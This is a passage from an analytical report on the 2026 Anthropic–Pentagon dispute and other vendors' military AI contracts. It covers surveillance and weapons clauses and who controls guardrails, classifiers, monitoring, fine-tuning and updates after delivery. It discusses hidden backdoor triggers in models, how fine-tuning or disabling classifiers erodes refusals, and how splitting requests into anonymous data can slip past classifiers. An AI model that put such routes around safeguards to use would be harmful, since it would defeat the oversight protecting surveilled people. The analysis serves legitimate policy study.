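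Amodei gave Michael a technical reason for each prohibition. The reason for the one on autonomous warfare was unreliability, which he later cited in public. On surveillance, Anthropic feared that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Amodei wrote in an email on 15 January that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models and were "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise.

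Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A contract that lifted a restriction once a model passed agreed tests could resolve a concern about reliability, but not an objection of principle. Such a temporary restriction might have worked for autonomous weapons, at least. Amodei accepted that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help improve their reliability, but said that the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

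Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would exclude it as a supply-chain risk or might use emergency production powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the military move to another provider.

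### Did Anthropic want to approve operations?

In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said in a court declaration that he meant a meeting on 4 December. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and it treated the alleged remark as an offer to make exceptions. Michael's declaration also dates from late March, after Anthropic had sued, so it is weaker evidence than a note from the meeting would be.

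Both descriptions could still fit the same conversation. A ban without exceptions gives a vendor nothing to decide during an operation. If the vendor offers exceptions on request, the ban becomes less strict, but a commander under missile attack may have to wait for a company employee to answer the phone. Michael had good reason to reject that arrangement if Anthropic proposed it. The parties could have avoided the need for such calls by writing the exceptions into the contract, for instance to permit automatic defence against incoming missiles.

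Michael also cited a comment to a software vendor in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court's record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to that use. The executive's question was not a veto, although officials might reasonably have wondered what Anthropic would do next.

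### OpenAI's clauses of February 2026

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February. The next day, it published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. The published clauses are narrower than these red lines.

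Tillipman noted in March that OpenAI had not identified the type of contract. Documents The Intercept obtained include an amendment dated 27 February, which suggests that OpenAI and the Pentagon extended their 2025 prototype agreement. If so, the contract is an other transaction agreement with negotiated remedies. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot tell what it requires.

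The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. This permission adds no restriction to existing law. The reference to protocols could add one, but Howard and Versweyveld doubted in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that established protocols exist, and expected that the military could set its own.

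**Autonomous weapons.** The contract prohibits the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026) told Hegseth in a letter. The restriction therefore depends largely on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon interprets and can change.

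Even the current policy may not help OpenAI much. Directive 3000.09 calls for "human judgment", while the contract refers to "human control". Pentagon lawyers could argue that an officer need only exercise judgment when launching a weapon and that nothing requires control afterwards. OpenAI could answer that the parties must have meant the clause to prohibit something. The clause on "high-stakes decisions" has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that already require a human decision-maker's approval.

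**Surveillance.** For intelligence work, the February text required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and with several other authorities. These include the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities. The text also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". An agency that follows those authorities can say its monitoring is constrained, no matter how many people it monitors.

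OpenAI defended this approach by saying that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to do it. Amodei objected that some of this surveillance is legal because it relies on purchased records. The companies disagreed less about what AI should do than about how much surveillance the law already prevented. Amodei had the better argument about the February wording, since purchased data might not count as "private information".

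A contract that repeats the law can still help the vendor. Tillipman explained in Washington Technology that OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own contract. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract. It would first have to learn of the violation, which is one reason it also relies on technical controls.

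### The amendment of March 2026

After the public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Michael to rework the surveillance terms. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they had agreed on new language by 2 March but had not formally signed it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

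Under the amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US nationals or "U.S. persons", a legal term that includes citizens and permanent residents. The amendment adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This addresses the gap Amodei had identified.

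The amendment is broader than Anthropic's prohibition in one respect. It omits the word "mass", so, read literally, it would cover the surveillance of one American. But the amendment's prohibition begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws" and then names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. Tillipman said this opening could either reinforce the prohibition or limit it to what those laws already forbid, and found the second reading more likely.

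The reference to FISA supports the Pentagon's side, because that statute lets the government watch an American if a court finds that the person is probably working for a foreign power. The parties presumably did not mean to ban surveillance that a court had approved. The sentence on purchased data is OpenAI's best evidence, because the government could already buy much of this information legally, and the sentence would achieve very little if it prohibited only illegal surveillance. A reviewer could give effect to both parts by allowing surveillance that a law specifically authorises and prohibiting searches of purchased data that are legal only because no law forbids them.

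The word "intentionally" could also exempt foreseeable surveillance of Americans. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of a suspected foreign spy, and the answer includes a detailed profile of the suspect's American neighbour. The Pentagon could say that it intended to investigate the spy and obtained the profile by accident. Tillipman warned that the exception might "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defined domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results or required staff to treat them as regulated events. The second sentence does not solve the problem, because it covers only "deliberate" monitoring.

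The Pentagon will normally decide what the law allows and what its analyst intended. Tillipman contrasted this with Anthropic's proposal, in which the vendor would have kept the power to enforce an explicit ban. OpenAI can challenge the Pentagon's reading later, but the published text gives it no right to approve a search beforehand.

OpenAI also says that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This limit should be easier to check than one based on intention, because it depends on who the user is. But OpenAI reported it separately from the new contract language, so it is unclear whether the contract includes it.

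### Does OpenAI's contract freeze the law?

OpenAI wrote that the February text of its contract refers to laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the current standards would therefore continue to apply even if the government changed them. When someone on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that the company "intended it to mean" the law at signing.

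The published wording gives that claim little support. Only the reference to Directive 3000.09 has a date, "dtd 25 January 2023". Tillipman suggested in Washington Technology that the date meant the parties had a particular version in mind, but wanted to see whether the contract adopts the directive "as in effect on" a given day. Howard and Versweyveld argued that the sentence citing the directive only describes it and creates no duty.

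That last argument probably goes too far, since the sentence requires any use of AI in autonomous systems to "undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing". OpenAI could reasonably call this a promise to test that would still apply if the directive changed. But only the testing requirement would be protected in this way. The prohibition on independently directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a new policy could remove the need for human control while the duty to test remained.

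To interpret the undated references, Howard and Versweyveld relied partly on *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings institutions that took over failing competitors, and Congress later abolished those rules. The institutions' contracts required them to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations. The Supreme Court read this as a duty to follow the law as it changed, not as a promise that it would stay the same. The case supports reading "all lawful purposes" as purposes that are lawful at the time of use. OpenAI's private intention would not change that reading unless the Pentagon shared it and the contract reflected it.

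Parties to a contract can freeze the law that applies to it with a "freezing clause", which is mostly found in international investment agreements. Howard and Versweyveld doubted that such a clause would bind the US government, because no contract can take away Congress's power to legislate. This objection is weaker for a limit on how the Pentagon uses one product. If Congress permitted more surveillance, the Pentagon could obey the new law and still keep a promise not to do that surveillance with OpenAI's model. The promise would conflict with the law if Congress required the Pentagon to use the model in a way the contract prohibited. Even in *Winstar*, Congress was free to change the rules, but the government was liable for breaking its contracts.

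OpenAI could therefore have obtained a workable frozen term if the Pentagon had agreed to clear wording, such as a statement that the 2023 directive would apply until the contract expired. The unpublished sections might contain something similar, although the company had strong reason to publish its best evidence.

### A disputed draft on refusals

The Pentagon also wanted OpenAI's models to refuse fewer requests. One of the released documents described "Mission Models" for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement did not include it.

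The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation and promised to provide the correct version. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. The draft is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon requested, but not of what OpenAI accepted.

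### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

In late April 2026, Google amended its existing Pentagon contract to cover classified work, Tom's Hardware reported. The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). That wording comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, not from a published contract.

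According to CGTN (2026), which carried Reuters' account of that report, Google and the Pentagon agreed that the system is not meant for, and "should not" be used for, mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

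Google's "should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not", and may express an expectation rather than a duty. The condition about human oversight seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the Pentagon could argue that Google's terms permit mass surveillance as long as a person supervises it. A Google spokesperson used a similar phrase in a statement quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), so the ambiguity may not come from the journalists' summary. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

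Less is known about xAI. Warren's letter refers to a February 2026 deal to use its Grok model in classified systems. Altman told OpenAI staff he assumed xAI would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted, but a competitor's guess is not evidence of xAI's contract terms. The papers The Intercept received for Google and xAI lack the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's, but this shows little because the government had not yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks.

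On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies for AI on classified networks. The final version of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that some reports counted seven because the Pentagon added Oracle several hours after the others. The War Department's document is a press release, so its phrase "lawful operational use" may not be the wording of any contract.

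| Supplier | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Duty to adjust filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | None reported |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" |
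| Google, as reported | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | The same, including target selection | Yes, at the government's request |
| SpaceX/xAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle | Not public | Not public | Not public |

In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies a narrower permission than it had offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She complained that the Pentagon had ignored earlier requests from Congress. Without those answers, the public cannot tell whether Anthropic asked for unusually strict terms or negotiated less successfully.

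Michael defended the new agreements mainly by arguing that the Pentagon should never have depended on one model, even without a dispute with Anthropic. He told reporters in September that the leading developer may change every month, and that soldiers could be left with a model that had fallen behind. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had by then moved about 90 percent of its classified work away from Anthropic. Warren suspected that officials were also using the other suppliers to press Anthropic to give up its limits. Both could be true, because having several suppliers protects a buyer from failures and gives it more bargaining power.

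### One surveillance request under three types of term

A vendor can write a limit as a standalone prohibition, a restatement of the law, or a reference to the law as it stood on a specific date. The differences may not be apparent until the government changes a rule.

Suppose a Pentagon directive in force in 2026 lets analysts search Americans' location and browsing records only for a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The Pentagon withdraws the directive in 2028. An analyst then asks a model to combine purchased records on two million Americans and list everyone who attended a series of protests. The analyst has no foreign intelligence purpose, and in this example no other law forbids the search.

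- **Free-standing prohibition:** "The government will not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans." The search breaks the contract in 2028, just as it would have in 2026.
- **Restatement of law:** "The government will search Americans' records only as applicable law and policy allow." The search would have broken the contract in 2026 but is allowed in 2028.
- **Frozen reference:** "The directive in effect on 1 March 2026 governs such searches until this contract ends." The search still breaks the contract in 2028, although the directive no longer exists.

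A frozen reference would not help if the search had already been legal in 2026, because it would preserve the gap in the law. It may also fail if the Pentagon keeps the directive but adopts a new legal opinion that the directive never covered purchased data. The contract would fix the directive's wording but not its interpretation, and the vendor would have to show that the new opinion was wrong. A free-standing prohibition avoids both problems, although the parties may still argue about what "mass surveillance" means. The analyst can also follow such a prohibition more easily than a directive that the Pentagon withdrew months earlier.

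The real contracts do not fit these types perfectly. Anthropic's terms would prohibit the 2028 search, since two million people is "mass" by any ordinary meaning. OpenAI's February text was mostly a restatement and would probably allow the search. Its March amendment is closer to a free-standing prohibition, and the sentence on purchased data gives OpenAI a good argument that the search would still break the contract. The Pentagon would reply that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" made the prohibition depend on rules that had since changed.

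Google would have a harder case under its reported terms, because it would need to show that "should not" creates a duty and that a supervisor's review of the list of protesters was not "appropriate human oversight". If the other suppliers agreed only to "lawful operational use", their contracts would allow the search as soon as the Pentagon withdrew the directive.

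## Control of guardrails and model updates after delivery

A contract may forbid the analyst in the last example to search two million Americans' records, but it cannot stop the analyst from asking the model to do it. A guardrail might block that request. Whether the vendor's guardrail still works after delivery depends mainly on where the model runs and who administers it.

### Four layers of control

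Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. The resulting behaviour is spread across the model's weights, so nobody can read it as a list of rules or switch it off with a setting. Trained refusals work best when the danger is clear from the request itself, such as a question about how to make a nerve agent. They are a poor way to enforce Anthropic's two prohibitions, which depend on circumstances that usually aren't in the model's input, such as whether an officer will review its list of targets.

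A classifier's operator can adjust it within minutes, without retraining the model, by changing the score at which it blocks a request, and can use different settings for different customers. A customer that runs the classifier itself can also easily turn it off.

Monitoring prevents nothing by itself, but it creates a record that can reveal patterns no single request shows. One search for an American's address looks routine, while 50,000 in a week may amount to mass surveillance. The record only helps if someone reads it and has a reason to care about the vendor's restriction.

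Account control determines who can log in, so it is better suited to restricting who uses a model than what they use it for. OpenAI, for example, could keep the Pentagon's intelligence agencies off its service by not giving them accounts, although someone in another office could still pass on the model's answers. Customers can cut off access too. After President Trump ordered agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, the federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

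### Where the model runs

The table shows who normally holds each control in four settings. A contract can change some of the entries.

| | Vendor-run cloud | Government-controlled classified network | Device, such as a drone or laptop | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained refusals** | Remain, and the vendor can replace the model | Remain until the customer retrains or replaces the model | Remain until the customer retrains or replaces the model | Remain until any user retrains the model |
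| **Classifiers** | The vendor runs and updates them | Work only if the customer runs them | The customer can remove them, and the device may lack the computing power for them | Each user decides |
| **Monitoring** | The vendor can read the records if the contract and security rules allow | The customer holds the records | Records stay on the device until someone collects them | The vendor sees nothing |
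| **Account control** | The vendor can suspend users, unless the contract forbids it | The customer | Whoever has the device | None |

A vendor has the powers in the first column only if its own staff can administer the model and the software around it. A model that runs in a cloud may still be outside its vendor's control. Claude ran in a cloud, on computers that AWS provided for classified work, and Anthropic could not access it there.

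A vendor's limits are hardest to enforce on devices such as drones. A drone has to work when an enemy jams its radio, so the vendor cannot count on a connection to run classifiers, collect records or suspend access. The vendor could make the model stop working unless someone renews a digital key, but the Pentagon would reasonably regard that as a kill switch. The vendor also has a commercial reason to keep its best models off such devices, because an enemy that captured one might be able to copy the model's weights.

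Openly released weights give the military the most independence. Nvidia, one of the Pentagon's suppliers for classified networks, publishes such models. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep, alter and run it without asking the developer, and the developer may never learn who the users are. A licence can still prohibit certain uses, but the developer would have only the legal remedies described earlier and could not enforce the licence by cutting off service.

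### What the court record shows about Claude Gov

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has some of the same protections in altered form. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the company trained Claude Gov to be better at handling classified material, which the commercial model may refuse to work with. So Anthropic had already loosened some refusals for the military before their dispute.

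Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see these scores, so only the Pentagon or its contractors could use them to find a breach of the usage policy. Anthropic told the court that it also has no access to classifiers or "probes", small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity.

Anthropic cannot see users' prompts because they stay on a network that it cannot enter. In a statement quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic executive Ramasamy wrote that "Anthropic personnel cannot, for example, log into a DoW system" to change or disable a model during an operation. Ramasamy added that the company could provide updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

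These facts come mostly from Anthropic's own witnesses, who had an incentive to describe the company as harmless. The Pentagon did not contradict them, though it had strong reasons to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence "unrebutted" and noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

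In his memo of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during "ongoing warfighting operations", that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The record is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic could disable the model, at least for a copy already on a military network. It is also evidence against the claim about drift as Michael put it, since a delivered model is static and Anthropic cannot send it anything. A milder version of his worry is still valid, because a fixed model can become less useful as the world changes, for instance when an enemy fields a vehicle that did not exist when the developer trained the model. That would be a reason to want updates, but the vendor would not have caused the problem.

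Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. A developer could in principle train a model to act normally until it received a particular phrase, and testers who never used the phrase would miss it. This risk applies to every model the Pentagon did not train. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon's preferred "all lawful uses" wording would not reduce it, which seems right because a vendor can agree to any permitted use and still deliver a flawed or deceptive model.

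### How the Pentagon tests a new version

The cloud provider and the Pentagon run security tests on each new Claude model and evaluate its behaviour with prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare the model's answers with its baseline results and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record contained no discussion of this testing or explanation of why it would fail to detect drift or hidden bias. This was a serious gap in the Pentagon's case, because testing is the obvious protection against a supplier the buyer does not fully trust.

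Tests are better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one in every thousand lawful requests for one kind of mission. If testers try 1,000 such requests, they have a 37 percent chance of seeing no wrongful refusals. They would need about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5 percent, assuming their prompts resemble the ones soldiers will write. An agency that wants to test ten kinds of mission this way would need about 30,000 prompts for each version. Software can run that many quickly, but people have to write realistic prompts and decide which refusals were wrong.

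### OpenAI's cloud and its safety stack

OpenAI kept the controls that Anthropic gave up. Its deployment is cloud-only, and it runs and updates the "safety stack" itself, which consists of the classifiers and other protective software around the model. OpenAI says it provides no models with their "guardrails off" or without safety training, and none for "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those on a drone).

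OpenAI had stayed out of classified work until then because, it says, its safeguards were not ready. It also criticised unnamed competitors for removing guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies. If it meant Anthropic, the criticism is partly fair, although Anthropic's two prohibitions were worded more plainly than OpenAI's February contract.

Amodei also criticized OpenAI, calling its reported safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published and the government later cited in court. The phrase is weak evidence because he was writing about a rival on the night it took over the business his company had just lost. The public cannot check OpenAI's own account because the relevant section of its contract is secret.

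Running OpenAI's models only in the cloud does not prevent their use in all fully autonomous weapons. The company argues that it does, because such weapons "would require edge deployment", but this applies only to weapons that must choose targets after losing contact with their base. A weapon with a working data link could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre. Ukraine's use of satellite links for drones shows that such connections are practical in war, though fragile. Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out some autonomous weapons and makes others less reliable, and OpenAI still needs its classifiers or its contract to prevent the uses that remain possible.

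OpenAI also says its cloud lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It is in a much better position to do so than Anthropic was, if its classifiers process the actual prompts. The classifiers could detect a request to monitor a list of named Americans, but they would have more trouble with a request to sort a table of anonymous phone locations that another program might later match to names.

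The last part of OpenAI's arrangement is staff with security clearances. Engineers work alongside the government, and safety researchers are "in the loop". They can explain an unexpected refusal by the model within hours, and may notice a forbidden use that software missed. Under secrecy rules, an engineer who discovers such a use generally can't describe it to colleagues without clearances, and certainly not to the press, so OpenAI would need cleared executives or lawyers who could decide whether to object.

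Anthropic described its own cleared engineers differently. It told the court in its brief that they would see a deployed model only if the Pentagon gave them access, and would work under the Pentagon's direction. The companies were answering different accusations, with Anthropic trying to show a court that it could not interfere and OpenAI trying to show the public that it could watch the military.

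### When a classifier blocks a lawful request

Suppose an Army planner asks an OpenAI model how a nerve agent would spread through a valley, to decide where troops need protective suits. The request is lawful, but a chemical-weapons classifier blocks it. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", while OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. In Washington Technology, Tillipman asked whether that permission or OpenAI's discretion would prevail, and concluded that the answer is in contract language that nobody has published.

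OpenAI could argue that permission to use a product is not a promise that the product will do everything the customer wants. The Pentagon "may use the AI System", and the system arguably includes its safety software. The sentence granting this permission also makes it subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI's classifiers fit that description poorly, though, because the company can rewrite them at any time.

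The Pentagon would reply that a right to every lawful use is worth little if the vendor can narrow it by changing a setting. It could point out that the sentence also contains the words "operational requirements", which seem to refer to military needs. It could add that a party with discretion under a contract normally has to use it in good faith, and may not use it to take back what the other side bargained for.

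On that last argument, the reason for the block could matter more than the block itself. OpenAI could easily defend a chemical weapons filter that applies to all its customers, even if the filter sometimes makes mistakes. It would have more difficulty defending a classifier set to stop all help with air strikes, because it would be using software to impose a ban it had not obtained in negotiations.

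If a vendor's filter blocks a request, the request stays blocked while the lawyers argue. Under a usage restriction like Anthropic's, the Pentagon can go ahead, and the vendor can only complain afterwards, if it finds out. OpenAI may therefore have more practical power over military use than Anthropic did, although it accepted the permission for all lawful uses that Anthropic refused. Tillipman called this ironic in Washington Technology, given the Pentagon's objection to private companies constraining the military. The Pentagon could answer that it trusts a supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses to operate its filters in that spirit. But it could lose that trust, and the supplier's next chief executive may have different views.

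Wrongful blocks would be a nuisance even if the military and a vendor trusted each other. If military users sent a million lawful requests a day and a classifier wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would block 1,000 lawful requests daily. AI agents make the problem worse because they take many steps to finish a task. At the same error rate per step, about 5 percent of 50-step tasks would be wrongly blocked at least once, if errors were independent.

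Google seems to have given the Pentagon control of guardrails after delivery by agreeing to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", as 9to5Google quotes the deal. Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner listed this promise among his objections and said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, according to Fortune (2026).

Google may therefore run its own filters and still have little control over them. The word "assist" leaves some doubt about whether Google could refuse a particular request, such as one to switch off a filter against biological weapons. The phrase "settings and filters" seems to describe software around the model, so the Pentagon might not be able to demand that Google retrain the model.

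A contract could handle wrongful blocks without giving either the military or the vendor complete control. It could list a few filters that always stay on, such as those for biological weapons, with exceptions for named defensive units. For everything else, a senior officer could override a block by recording a reason, and cleared staff from the military and the vendor could review the overrides every month. A planner whose question about nerve agents was blocked would get an answer the same day, and the vendor would learn of any pattern in the overrides.

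### Fine-tuning by the customer

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. The military has good reasons to want it, because a public model may not know the format of an Army order or may refuse to discuss casualties with a medical planner.

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce a model's refusals. If the Army trains a model on thousands of artillery questions with direct answers, the model will learn to answer such questions, and may also refuse less on other subjects. This can happen even if none of the examples is dangerous and nobody meant to weaken a guardrail. The Army could also train the model to be more careful, for instance by teaching it to ask for confirmation whenever a target is close to a hospital.

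A vendor that runs the fine-tuning on its own computers can inspect the training examples, test the model's refusals afterwards, and keep its classifiers in place as a second barrier. A customer that has the weights can fine-tune the model alone, and the vendor may never know. The licence determines whether this is allowed. The Pentagon's standard rights in noncommercial software include modification, but a vendor's commercial licence can forbid it.

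When the Pentagon retrains a model privately, the vendor's test results no longer describe the model in use, so the Pentagon has to test it again. If the retrained model then mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the vendor will blame the retraining and the Pentagon may blame the original model. The contract could allow fine-tuning on condition that the Pentagon repeats an agreed set of refusal tests and tells the vendor only whether the model passed. The vendor would then learn, without seeing any classified examples, whether its guardrails still worked.

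### Why updates give the vendor influence again

The Pentagon could keep a delivered copy of Claude Gov unchanged for years, and Anthropic would have no technical way to stop it. But the Pentagon does not want to use old models, and Hegseth's January memo gives it 30 days to adopt each new public release.

Within those 30 days, the vendor may need to adapt the public model for national security work, and then the cloud provider has to check its security, the Pentagon has to evaluate it, and an integrator has to make sure it works inside a system such as Maven. If the vendor delivers an adapted model on day 15, the others have about two weeks for their work.

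Hegseth's deadline thus makes it harder to free the military from vendors' limits, as he wants to do. Each new model contains whatever refusals the developer has chosen, and a shorter test period gives officials less time to find the ones they dislike. A vendor that releases four models a year has four chances to change what the military's software will do. If the Pentagon updated once every two years, the vendor would have far fewer chances, but the military might be using a worse model than its opponents.

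When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it wrote in its *Order* (2026) that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, with built-in "safeguards" against uses the company considered harmful. The court told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates.

Anthropic answered that it could influence a model only before deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the judges who upheld the exclusion in September reasoned that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Their ruling therefore did not depend on whether Anthropic had a kill switch.

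The court was right that a buyer with a fixed copy still depends on the vendor. Anthropic's description of a static model is accurate on any given day, but over several years the Pentagon would be using a series of models that Anthropic had trained. Michael had made a similar point when he cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights".

A vendor's influence over the next version is much weaker than control during an operation, because the Pentagon can reject the new model. A commander in the middle of a campaign would keep the version already in use. However, the Pentagon might accept a new model for its better performance and find out later that it refuses something important. Tests and a fallback model can reduce that risk.

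The court treated a vendor's influence over future versions as a security concern, and that reasoning also applies to every other company that supplies the Pentagon with closed models. It applies more strongly to OpenAI, which can update classifiers on a running service without delivering anything. The technology trade group CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for commercial firms.

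### Contract terms for updates

Ordinary contract terms can address most of the Pentagon's legitimate fears about updates. In its brief, Anthropic listed acceptance criteria, mission-specific deployment limits, and operational controls among the measures Hegseth could have tried before excluding the company. It also said it had offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations.

A specific promise would be more useful to a commander than a general disclaimer. The vendor could agree not to alter, slow down or disable an accepted version of the model during the contract. It could keep its ban on autonomous weapons too, because the ban would bind the customer without giving the vendor the power to disable the model.

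A contract can name a version of the model and let the Pentagon keep using it for a set period. This requires little from the vendor if the model runs on a military network, but if it runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor has to pay to reserve computers for an old model. The definition of "version" has to include the classifiers, their settings and the standing instructions that the vendor gives the model. Otherwise the vendor could change what users can do without changing the weights. Fixed versions also benefit vendors, since they know which guardrails they tested.

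**Notice of changes.** Notice helps the Pentagon only if it arrives before the change. GSA's seven-day rule, described earlier, does not clearly require advance notice. Vendors need an exception for emergencies, such as a newly discovered trick that makes a model explain how to build a biological weapon. The contract could allow an immediate change then, provided the vendor tells the Pentagon at once and restores the old settings if the change disrupts an operation.

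The two sides can agree in advance on acceptance tests, which specify tasks that a new version must perform and requests that it must refuse. If the new version fails, the Pentagon keeps the old one and doesn't pay for the replacement. The Pentagon should keep some of its test prompts secret, because a vendor that knew them all could train the model to pass. The list of required refusals protects the vendor by preventing the Pentagon from calling every refusal a defect.

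In software escrow, a neutral third party holds a copy of the vendor's software and releases it to the customer if a stated event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. An escrow for an AI model would have to include its weights, the code that runs them and instructions for setting up the computers. It would be most valuable for models that the Pentagon can use only through the vendor's cloud.

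It is difficult to choose which events should release the escrowed copy. The Pentagon would want the copy if the vendor suspended service during an operation. The vendor would fear that officials might break a usage restriction, wait for the suspension and then collect the weights. The contract could prevent this by keeping the usage restrictions in force for the released copy and by having a cleared arbitrator confirm that the event took place. The escrow holder would also need excellent security, because foreign intelligence services would want to steal the weights. Escrow preserves only the existing model, so the Pentagon would still need a supplier for the next one.

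A second supplier protects the Pentagon against almost everything a single vendor might do, including refusing to supply the next model, but only if the second supplier's model is already on the network and has passed tests on the same missions. When Hegseth excluded Anthropic, he allowed up to six months to switch to other products, even though the department had several AI suppliers.

Changing vendors may also fail to remove a restriction, because suppliers may refuse the same requests. If every leading developer trains its models to decline certain requests about biological weapons, the Pentagon would have to persuade one of them to build an exception, fine-tune a copy it controls, or train its own model.

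## The Pentagon's powers to exclude or compel a vendor

The Pentagon's simplest response to a vendor's limits is to stop buying from it. It can let an agreement expire, terminate it for convenience or give the next one to a competitor. The Supreme Court recognised this power in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), and nobody in the Anthropic dispute questioned it.

The First Amendment bars the government from ending a contract to punish a company for speaking on public matters, unless the government's interests as a customer outweigh the company's right to speak. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the government's lawyer would not say yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

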